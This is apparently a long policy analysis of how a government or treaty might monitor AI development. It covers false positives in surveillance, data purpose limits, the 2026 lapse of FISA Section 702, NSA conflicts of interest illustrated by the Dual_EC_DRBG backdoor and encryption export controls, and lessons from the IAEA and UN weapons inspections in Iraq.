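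Suppose 10 of the 100,000 people who could do the forbidden research are doing it, and an agency has a test that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The test would probably catch all 10 violators. It would also flag 1% of the 99,990 innocent researchers, or about 1,000 people, so a flagged researcher would have only about a 1% chance of being guilty. With 10,000 researchers, which is within Scher and colleagues' estimate, the test would still flag about 100 innocent people along with the 10 violators.

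A 1% error rate is a generous assumption. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie detectors, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people.

A second test with the same error rate would cut the 1,000 innocent suspects to about 10 only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, and often they would not be. For example, a researcher who leaves a large company, buys chips and stops publishing may be starting a lawful business, but would look suspicious in both payment records and messages. The second test would also require officials to look more closely at the lives of 1,000 innocent people, and the resulting files could then be used for other purposes. A flag from the first test should therefore lead to a milder step, such as a voluntary interview, before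 anyone reads the person's messages.

### Purpose limits, minimisation and deletion

A purpose limit forbids officials from using data for anything other than the purpose they collected it for. Germany adopted an unusually strict one for data from its motorway tolls on lorries, which began in 2005. The law barred all other uses, even by police investigating a serious crime. When a lorry driver spent years shooting at other vehicles on German motorways, detectives could not search the toll records, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in 2013. The limit stayed in force in a case where many people would have wanted an exception, but it slowed the police down while drivers were in danger.

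A legislature can also remove a purpose limit in a crisis. US law made census answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942, during the Second World War. The Census Bureau then gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. A treaty might make such a change harder because other governments would have to agree, but those governments might not object to one another's domestic spying.

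The most useful limit on AI monitoring would forbid agencies to give chip registers, power data or researchers' files to police, tax and immigration authorities. It would also make monitoring more effective, since owners would have less reason to hide chips if registering them could not lead to a tax audit. An absolute ban would be hard to defend if an analyst came across plans for a murder. Congress banned searches of Section 702 data made only to find evidence of crimes, but it made narrow exceptions for searches to prevent death or serious injury and to find material that the law requires prosecutors to hand over. ODNI counted 1,081 searches under these exceptions in the year to November 2025, all for court cases. An AI law could include similar exceptions, requiring a judge's approval and a published count of their use.

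Minimisation rules apply inside the agency, but the FBI had such rules when it made its improper searches, so written rules were not enough. The inspector general credits several practical changes with reducing violations, including requirements that staff opt in to including Section 702 data, write down their reason and get approval before searching. Staff at the federal privacy board, PCLOB, also found that prior approval had reduced violations. The FBI added most of these controls more than a decade after Section 702 began, and an AI monitoring system should have them from the start.

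Deleting files is the surest way to prevent new uses of them, and it matters most for researchers whom a test wrongly flags. But auditors need those researchers' files to find out how often the agency is wrong. The agency could delete its own copy soon after clearing someone, while an outside overseer keeps a sealed copy for a year or two and uses it only for audits.

None of these controls prevents a threshold from falling. An agency could keep every record secure, use it only to enforce the treaty and delete it on time, and still have to watch ten times as many people if the threshold fell.

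### The expiry of Section 702

A sunset clause makes the legislature vote again if it wants a power to continue. Section 702 always had one. Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that earlier renewals lasted more than five years, but the 2024 renewal ran for only two. That renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026.

Three days before the deadline, Congress extended the law by ten days. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that critics in both parties were holding out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. An amendment to require one had failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. Brookings cites a New York judge who accepted in December 2024 that it does, but the surveillance court has rejected that argument.

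Congress then moved the date again, to 12 June. A further extension failed because members of both parties opposed it, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting intelligence chief. Section 702 was then automatically repealed, although the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

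The collection continued because a clause in the law keeps existing court approvals and orders to companies in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had issued its latest yearly approval on 17 March, about a month before the original deadline, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. When Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008, the court ruled that its order was still valid, according to the Brennan Center. Companies that refuse now risk fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for surveillance reform, had argued in April that the programme would continue even if the statute expired.

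Six days before the expiry, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Without new legislation, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval runs out.

By late November Congress had not renewed the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would make it hard for members to vote against the surveillance alone. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants to require warrants, told Sledge that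 he had never felt so close to real reform.

Sunset clauses have therefore done more to change this programme than to stop it. Congress used the 2024 deadline to add the search rules, but supporters also used it to extend the programme to the drug trade and data centres. The 2026 deadline has so far neither ended the collection nor brought a new limit. An AI law could make its sunset clause more effective by ending all court approvals on the day the law expires and requiring officials to seal the data if the law is not renewed.

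Such a clause could cause trouble under a treaty. The 2026 renewal failed partly because of a quarrel over one appointment, and a similar quarrel could leave China doubting that the United States was still checking its own companies. Congress could avoid this by letting only the most intrusive powers expire, such as searches of researchers' messages, while keeping chip registration and inspections of large data centres.

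### The case against fixed limits

A rule that cannot change also helps people who want to get around it. If everyone knew that the 16-chip limit would never fall, a violator could wait until 16 chips were enough for dangerous work, then move that work to small data centres while inspectors went on visiting large ones. Tight controls on searching can carry risks too. Several officials whom the inspector general interviewed worried, as the privacy board's staff did, that the FBI might now search too rarely and miss a serious threat.

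This is a strong argument against freezing a compute threshold, but a weak one against limiting what officials do with the data. A ban on passing chip records to the tax office does not help anyone hide a training run. Requiring an agency to have specific facts before it reads a researcher's messages is a harder case, because it would probably let some careful violators escape. The 1,000 innocent suspects in the example are a good reason to accept some of that risk.

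Lowering the threshold could require officials to publish evidence that a dangerous ability now takes less compute, and the legislature to approve the change. The new threshold would lapse after two years unless the legislature voted for it again. Smaller owners could have lighter duties. Someone with 11 chips, for example, would have to register them and report any sale but would not have to admit inspectors or hand over activity logs. Since Scher and colleagues already think it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers, the treaty could explicitly prohibit it, so that no council or agency could begin such monitoring without a public amendment.

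## When the monitoring agency wants advanced AI for itself

Rules about data and thresholds depend on the officials who apply them, and those officials may want something from the companies they monitor. The NSA, for example, helps decide which AI models are dangerous enough to screen, but it also uses such models and wants more of them.

### Two conflicts of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator towards serving the industry's interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars. The companies therefore have good reason to organise, lobby and help friendly politicians, while most customers never notice the rule. Stigler pointed to the federal airline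 regulator, which had not admitted a new airline to the main domestic routes since 1938. A large AI developer could benefit similarly from a secret test that delayed smaller rivals.

Meetings and donations do not prove capture, since a regulator may side with a company because the company is right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asks accusers to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. Many accusations do not meet this standard. For example, the hope of a job in private practice does not prove that government lawyers went easy on the companies they prosecuted. When deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, those who left for firms that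 defend such companies had mostly pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill.

The second conflict arises, even without lobbying, when an agency has its own use for the technology it limits, as a spy agency does for a model that finds flaws in software. Eric Biber, a law professor, argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with conflicting goals tends to neglect the one that is harder to measure. The NSA might therefore neglect limiting AI, because it can count the intelligence reports that a new model helped to write but not the attacks prevented by holding a model back.

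### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, while also making nuclear weapons. In June 1956 its advisory committee on reactor safety warned that nobody knew enough to be sure a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC kept the warning from the public and approved construction in August. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but without a significant release of radiation.

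In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put its regulatory staff under a separate director. But the same commissioners still ran both regulation and development, and the division that developed reactors still controlled the money for safety research. This arrangement became a scandal in 1972, when the AEC held hearings on whether emergency cooling would work after a burst pipe. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts. The head of the development division had moved money from safety research on existing reactors to a new design he favoured.

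Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and got its own research office, while another agency took over promotion and weapons. This fixed the most obvious problem, which was that the same agency both promoted and licensed reactors.

When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, most of its regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. A valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had properly warned other operators.

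The split also left the government's own weapons plants outside the NRC's control. The Energy Department, which inherited them, both ran them and judged their safety. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that operated it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board for such plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

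Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in new reactors has little reason to approve them. Congress partly agreed in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that licensing does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A civilian AI testing agency could have the same problem if it took the blame for every accident and got no credit for useful models.

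### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones. A weak encryption standard can make foreign codes easier to break but leave American ones insecure. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make secret keys. The NSA designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006 as one of four approved methods.

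The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs *x*(*sQ*), the horizontal coordinate of the point *sQ*, with the first 16 bits removed, then replaces *s* with *x*(*sP*) and repeats.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can predict the generator's future output:

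1. Take one output and try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point *sQ*.
2. Multiply that point by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the result reveals the next secret number.
3. Check the guess against the next output. Every later number, including the keys, is now predictable.

Whoever made one point from the other would know *d*. In 2004, a NIST cryptographer asked where *Q* came from. A colleague on the standards project replied that the NSA had rejected a way of choosing *Q* that outsiders could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a conference in 2007, but NIST kept the random-number generator in the standard.

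In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had written the Dual_EC standard and deliberately built in the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied meaning to weaken the product. Nobody has published *d*, so the evidence is circumstantial, but no innocent explanation accounts well for the secrecy about *Q*. The NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, later said it was regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the standard after 2007, but he did not admit that it had planted a back door.

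A back door is also dangerous because others can use it. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that someone had altered its firewall software. Checkoway and colleagues (2016) showed that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* read customers' protected traffic.

NIST removed Dual_EC from its standard in 2015. Outside experts who reviewed its conduct told it to hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the experts did not tell it to stop. Although NIST had been legally separate from the NSA throughout, it had relied on the NSA's judgement about a method that its own staff had questioned.

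### Export controls on encryption

Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a State Department licence. The NSA reviewed applications, and its view usually prevailed. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for some products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using the university's computers. Foreign customers therefore got encryption that the NSA and others could break.

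Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the mathematics. The State Department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was censoring speech. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, counts as speech.

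In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules for publishing source code were unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, they had no firm deadline, and applicants could not get prompt review in court. The court withdrew the opinion that autumn to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent. In 2000, though, another appeals court also accepted that source code is speech.

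Litigation was only one reason for the change. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export, and more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Online shopping also needed secure connections. The rules of January 2000 let companies export most commercial encryption after a government review. But many websites continued to support the weak keys that the old rules had allowed for export. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force connections to roughly a third of encrypted websites to use those keys.

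A National Research Council panel studied encryption policy in 1996. Most of its members received classified briefings, but the panel still concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without secret information. Officials who say that only people with clearances can judge AI screening should have to explain why AI is different.

*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that the NSA is considering new restrictions on cryptography research. AI industry researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government clearances, ordinary customers would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The same two people said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November, which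 suggests that the companies complied with the agency's request for a pause. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Making the restrictions compulsory would raise Bernstein's question again. A ban on publishing a mathematical paper would be easier to challenge than a ban on releasing a model, because a model's weights are numbers that nobody reads. A voluntary arrangement would be harder to challenge than either ban.

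### The NSA's interest in AI models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all the models and would "take advantage of that". DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government computers, or testing classified networks with it. Kosiba also said humans would check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

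This is official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed three days after the June order on screening, tells the security agencies to work closely with AI companies and give their own staff the best frontier models "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from several companies. Its other instructions bring the NSA still closer to developers:

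- The NSA's AI Security Center must help develop partnerships with willing companies. The government may share threat intelligence with them, test models alongside their staff and help vet their employees.
- The NSA's director must help write standard methods for testing the AI systems that the security agencies use.
- Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off or change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
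- Agencies should cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

The NSA was using the preview version of Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. DiMolfetta reports that officials told the New York Times in August that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. It was also assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

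The NSA has reason to be impressed by advanced AI. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA has issued no official statement, so the claim rests on Warner's recollection of what Rudd told him. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also hopes AI can help analysts search large collections of data, speeding up work that takes days or weeks.

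The agency therefore needs good relations with a handful of suppliers, and they have reason to please it. Tucker reports that in August technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts while working with the White House on secret safety measures. Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as intelligence director, said in December that cooperation with the companies was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security", according to Caputo and colleagues. An official with both aims may find it hard to stop an American company from releasing a valuable model.

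These interests could make the agency either more lenient or stricter. It might treat a friendly supplier leniently. But the June order provides early access only to designated models, so the agency may see more models early by designating more. A long delay before public release would also give the NSA more time with a hacking tool that its targets don't have.

### From incentive to bias

The evidence shows that the NSA has an incentive to bias its decisions, but not that it has done so, and some of it suggests otherwise. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June when the administration restricted the model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency's wish to use the model evidently did not determine the outcome.

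The encryption warnings in December are also hard to explain as simple self-interest. If the NSA had wanted to keep the new weaknesses for spying, it could have said nothing. Instead it told operators of classified and military networks to replace vulnerable encryption faster, and VandeHei writes that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. But the guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods without saying whether anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither the government nor the companies have identified the affected standards (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Withholding those details protects people who have not yet upgraded, but it would also preserve any advantage the NSA has over foreign targets, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered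 more.

Four distortions would be worth looking for:

| Distortion | What it would look like | Records that could reveal it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a rival's model | A company that refuses government work waits longer than a supplier with a similar model | Test scores, dates and reasons for every model | Anthropic's models faced export controls during its dispute with the Pentagon, but officials gave a security reason |
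| Sparing a supplier | A dangerous model passes because the agency relies on its maker | The same records, plus the agency's contracts | None |
| Keeping discovered flaws | The agency exploits a weakness instead of reporting it | A log of each flaw and when its maker learned of it | A general warning about encryption that named no broken method |
| Exempting the state's own projects | A government laboratory trains a model that a company could not | A list of government training runs and models | New rules for security agencies, with a classified annex |

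The NSA has kept software flaws secret before. It used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the hacking tool built on it. Others then used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Since 2010 a government committee has decided case by case whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying, and the NSA serves as its secretariat. In the first public count of these decisions, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. Agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government discloses under this process, so a confidential testing agreement with an AI company might prevent officials from telling a software maker about a flaw.

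In August the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, DiMolfetta reports. The exclusion is odd for a safety programme, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. It would make sense if the agency mainly wanted early access, because the agency can download an open model like everyone else. But officials may simply have thought that a scheme built on limited early access does not suit models meant for everyone. Their written reasons would help settle the question, but the framework is secret.

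### National security exemptions

Laws on AI often leave out the state's own security work. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor. If the police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an intelligence agency must still follow the act, but the agency's security work remains outside it.

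The exemption partly reflects the EU's limited powers, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. It is also practical, since registering a military system could reveal to an enemy what it does. But the boundary depends on how governments describe their purposes. In 2020, however, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Britain avoid EU privacy law simply by citing national security when it ordered telephone companies to hand over customers' data.

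The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets governments exempt national security activities. Exempted activities are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention's own procedures do not apply to them.

The United States has loosened its restrictions on AI in national security. NSPM-11 revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), discarded requirements for several layers of review before agencies deploy AI. The new memorandum still forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and it requires agencies to test their systems. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right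 and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. The memorandum makes agency heads responsible for following the rules, so officials who want to adopt AI faster must also restrain its use.

Exempting military AI would do much more damage to a treaty limiting AI development than to the EU AI Act. The act mostly protects people from the ways others use AI, whereas a treaty would limit how capable any model becomes. A model trained by an army could be as dangerous as the same model trained by a company, and the army would probably have less outside scrutiny. Rivals would also assume the worst about any site they could not check. If the United States exempted its military laboratories, China would have little reason to open its own.

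### Separating the roles

The mildest remedy is to separate the people who test models from those who use them while leaving both inside the NSA. The AEC's experience after 1961 suggests that this is too weak if both groups answer to the same director. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's code-protection work to a separate agency. Obama did not do so, and in 2016 the NSA merged its code-protection and spying directorates. Germany and France separate the two functions. Germany created its information security office from part of its foreign intelligence service in 1991, and France's cyber defence agency answers to the prime minister.

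The equivalent for AI would be to give the designation to a civilian body such as CAISI, as Tillipman proposes. That would separate the tester from the main user, but not from the president, since CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House by November. Civilian and military officials could still feel pressure to approve a model the administration wanted.

A second remedy is to have both agencies test each model. The agencies were already competing for the work before the June order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to hacking models, but he wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Two assessments would expose some favouritism only if each team recorded its result before seeing the other's. When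 the teams disagreed, a named official outside both agencies could decide within a few days and send the reasons to Congress's intelligence committees. Developers would complain about going through the tests twice, which would be hardest for small ones.

A ban on operational use would more directly address the NSA's interest in using the models itself. Staff would test a submitted model on replica computer networks built for testing and keep complete logs for auditors. They would report any software flaws they found to the software's makers and give up access to the model when the test ended. If the NSA wanted the model for spying, it would have to buy it separately, after the decision on release.

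A safety test can be hard to distinguish from a spying operation. An exercise that measures how well Mythos finds weaknesses in a Chinese network also reveals those weaknesses to the NSA. A rule against using submitted models on other people's real networks would be easy to audit. The rule could include an exception for finding and repairing flaws in American government systems, which would address most of Himes's concern. The NSA would lose a few weeks' head start against foreign targets, which matters, but developers would have more reason to submit models if they knew that a safety test would not turn into a spying operation.

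Equal limits on government projects are harder to enforce. NSPM-11 calls for advanced, high-security computing centres, and a limit on compute would have to cover them. An inspector from outside the agency that runs a centre would need the clearances to enter, the right to examine its training records, and the power to stop a training run. The board that oversees nuclear weapons plants cannot stop work there, so it depends on the Energy Department to act on its advice.

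### The loss of expertise

Keeping an agency that wants advanced AI out of monitoring decisions can leave the people who make them knowing less than the agency does. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for civilian use, with advice from the NSA. Outsiders suspected a back door because IBM would not explain parts of the design. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM and the NSA had known of the technique since the 1970s and kept it secret, and DES was stronger because of that knowledge. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

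A civilian office that ignored the NSA might have approved a weaker design, but trusting the agency completely would still have left it with a short key. CAISI would have the same difficulty if the NSA said a model could damage foreign power grids but would not show the evidence. CAISI would need enough specialists of its own to question the claim, and enough money to keep them.

NIST partly solved the problem for encryption by holding a public competition. In 2016 it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose standards that could withstand quantum computers and to attack one another's proposals. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the later candidates in about an hour on a single processor core. The NSA gave advice, but NIST chose the winners from designs that outsiders had spent years trying to break. A hacking test has to stay secret, but officials could let several accredited laboratories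 examine it under secrecy agreements.

The NSA could also lend specialists to CAISI. They would advise in writing and have no part in buying or using the models they tested, and a civilian official would sign the decision. Some specialists would probably remain loyal to the agency they expected to return to, so CAISI's permanent staff would need to be able to repeat their tests.

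## International inspectors and national intelligence

A government has little reason to trust evidence from a rival's spy agency, especially if that agency wants advanced AI for itself. An international inspectorate could test such evidence with its own staff and report to a board on which both governments sit. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have worked roughly like this for decades. In Iraq in the 1990s, though, American intelligence used the inspectors' access for its own spying.

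### From a tip to a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has no spies. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), most of its information comes from states' own reports, which include about 700,000 entries on nuclear material a year, and from its inspections. It also reads public sources and buys satellite images from about 20 companies. Tips from other governments are a very small part of the total, but they can point to places that no state has declared.

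1. A government offers the IAEA information about another state. It may forbid the agency to show that state the evidence.
2. The agency's specialists judge whether the claim is technically plausible and compare it with declarations, inspection results, trade data and images.
3. If the claim still looks credible, the agency asks the accused state to explain. This is always the first follow-up step.
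4. Inspectors may then ask to visit the site and take samples.
5. The agency's head reports to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether the state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, and urged the IAEA to inspect it at once. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2018), issued five days later, said that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when needed. Inspectors sampled the site in February 2019 and found traces of processed uranium that Iran had not declared, but by then the containers Netanyahu had described were gone. Waiting kept the agency from looking like an arm of Israeli intelligence, but it also meant losing evidence. Somebody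 hiding an AI training run could delete its records in much less than five months.

The IAEA (2009) acknowledged that it has limited means of independently checking tips from governments, and said it could share a tip with Iran only if the government that supplied it agreed. Iran objected for years that it had to answer accusations based on documents it could not have copies of. The agency says that some tips have proved accurate and others not credible, but it gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the tips are.

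### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice. Governments lent it many of its experts and supplied intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane.

Iraq hid weapons and documents with the help of the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein, so UNSCOM began listening to their radios. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, got scanners from Israeli intelligence, and that inspectors at first carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The operation began in February 1996, according to a newspaper story archived by Global Policy Forum. By late 1997 the team was collecting more than it could process, and UNSCOM's leaders feared that the Iraqis would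 catch someone wearing the equipment.

In 1998 UNSCOM used an American eavesdropping device that sent intercepts by satellite to the NSA, which returned some of them to UNSCOM. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* attributes this account to an unnamed official and another source quoted in the Wall Street Journal. If the account is right, the NSA decided how much UN inspectors could learn from their own operation.

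The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story in January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that officials admitted installing equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. They said they had given UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the other intelligence as a by-product and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

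The officials reasonably blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its president, because nobody could have intercepted messages about one without hearing about the other. But the United States did not have to keep the material unrelated to weapons. Newspapers reported that this material helped American planners choose targets for air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

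A second operation, which no official has confirmed on the record, was worse. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House would not comment, and Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, denied knowing about it. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News notes that he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

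An article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) says the spying revelations ended UNSCOM, though the dates suggest the commission was already in serious trouble. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes. But the revelations confirmed what Iraq had long alleged and made it much harder for other governments to defend UNSCOM. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999, with France, Russia and China abstaining, according to the Washington Institute. Its successor's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

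The United States also lost information when the inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that, after they left, American agencies had no human source of their own inside the country reporting on its banned weapons.

A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's purposes. The new commission, UNMOVIC, followed this advice. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return. These rules would have prevented the arrangement that officials confirmed. They might not have prevented the hidden antennas, because an honest inspector can install equipment without knowing what is inside it. An AI inspectorate would have to buy its own equipment and let both the United States and China take apart samples of it.

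### The Iraq inspections of 2002 and 2003

When UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Iraq, the American and British governments were already saying that Iraq still had banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, asked governments to tell him where they believed the weapons were. In an article published by the IAEA, he counted about 700 inspections, none of which found weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found something at the sites intelligence agencies had named only three times: some nuclear documents, rocket boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons.

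On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite photographs as evidence that Iraq had cleaned up suspect sites before inspectors arrived. Nine days later Blix told the council that the evidence could be interpreted differently, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The inquiry records that he also said tips that led to nothing were still useful, because visiting those sites had helped to show that no banned items were there and that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country, which might explain some suspicious traffic.

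SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector's account, describes how the IAEA's nuclear inspectors interviewed Iraqi scientists and followed up leads from governments. One lead was a set of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. President Bush had used the claim in a speech in January. The IAEA received the letters in February and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. One bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

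The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 without a new Security Council resolution authorising force. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that if governments had given inspectors more time, they could have visited every site the agencies suspected and would have found nothing.

In fairness to the governments, the inspectors had not cleared Iraq. Blix told the council that missing items might not exist but that Iraq still had to account for them. In June 2003 he said he was not surprised that American troops had found nothing, but would not have been surprised by a discovery either (Arms Control Today, *Interview with Hans Blix*). Inspectors can rarely prove that something does not exist, but they can expose weak evidence that it does. In 2010 Blix told the British inquiry that people who were completely certain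 about the weapons had no idea where to find them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. Before approving action against a suspected secret AI project, a legislature could ask whether the people who are certain it exists know where it is.

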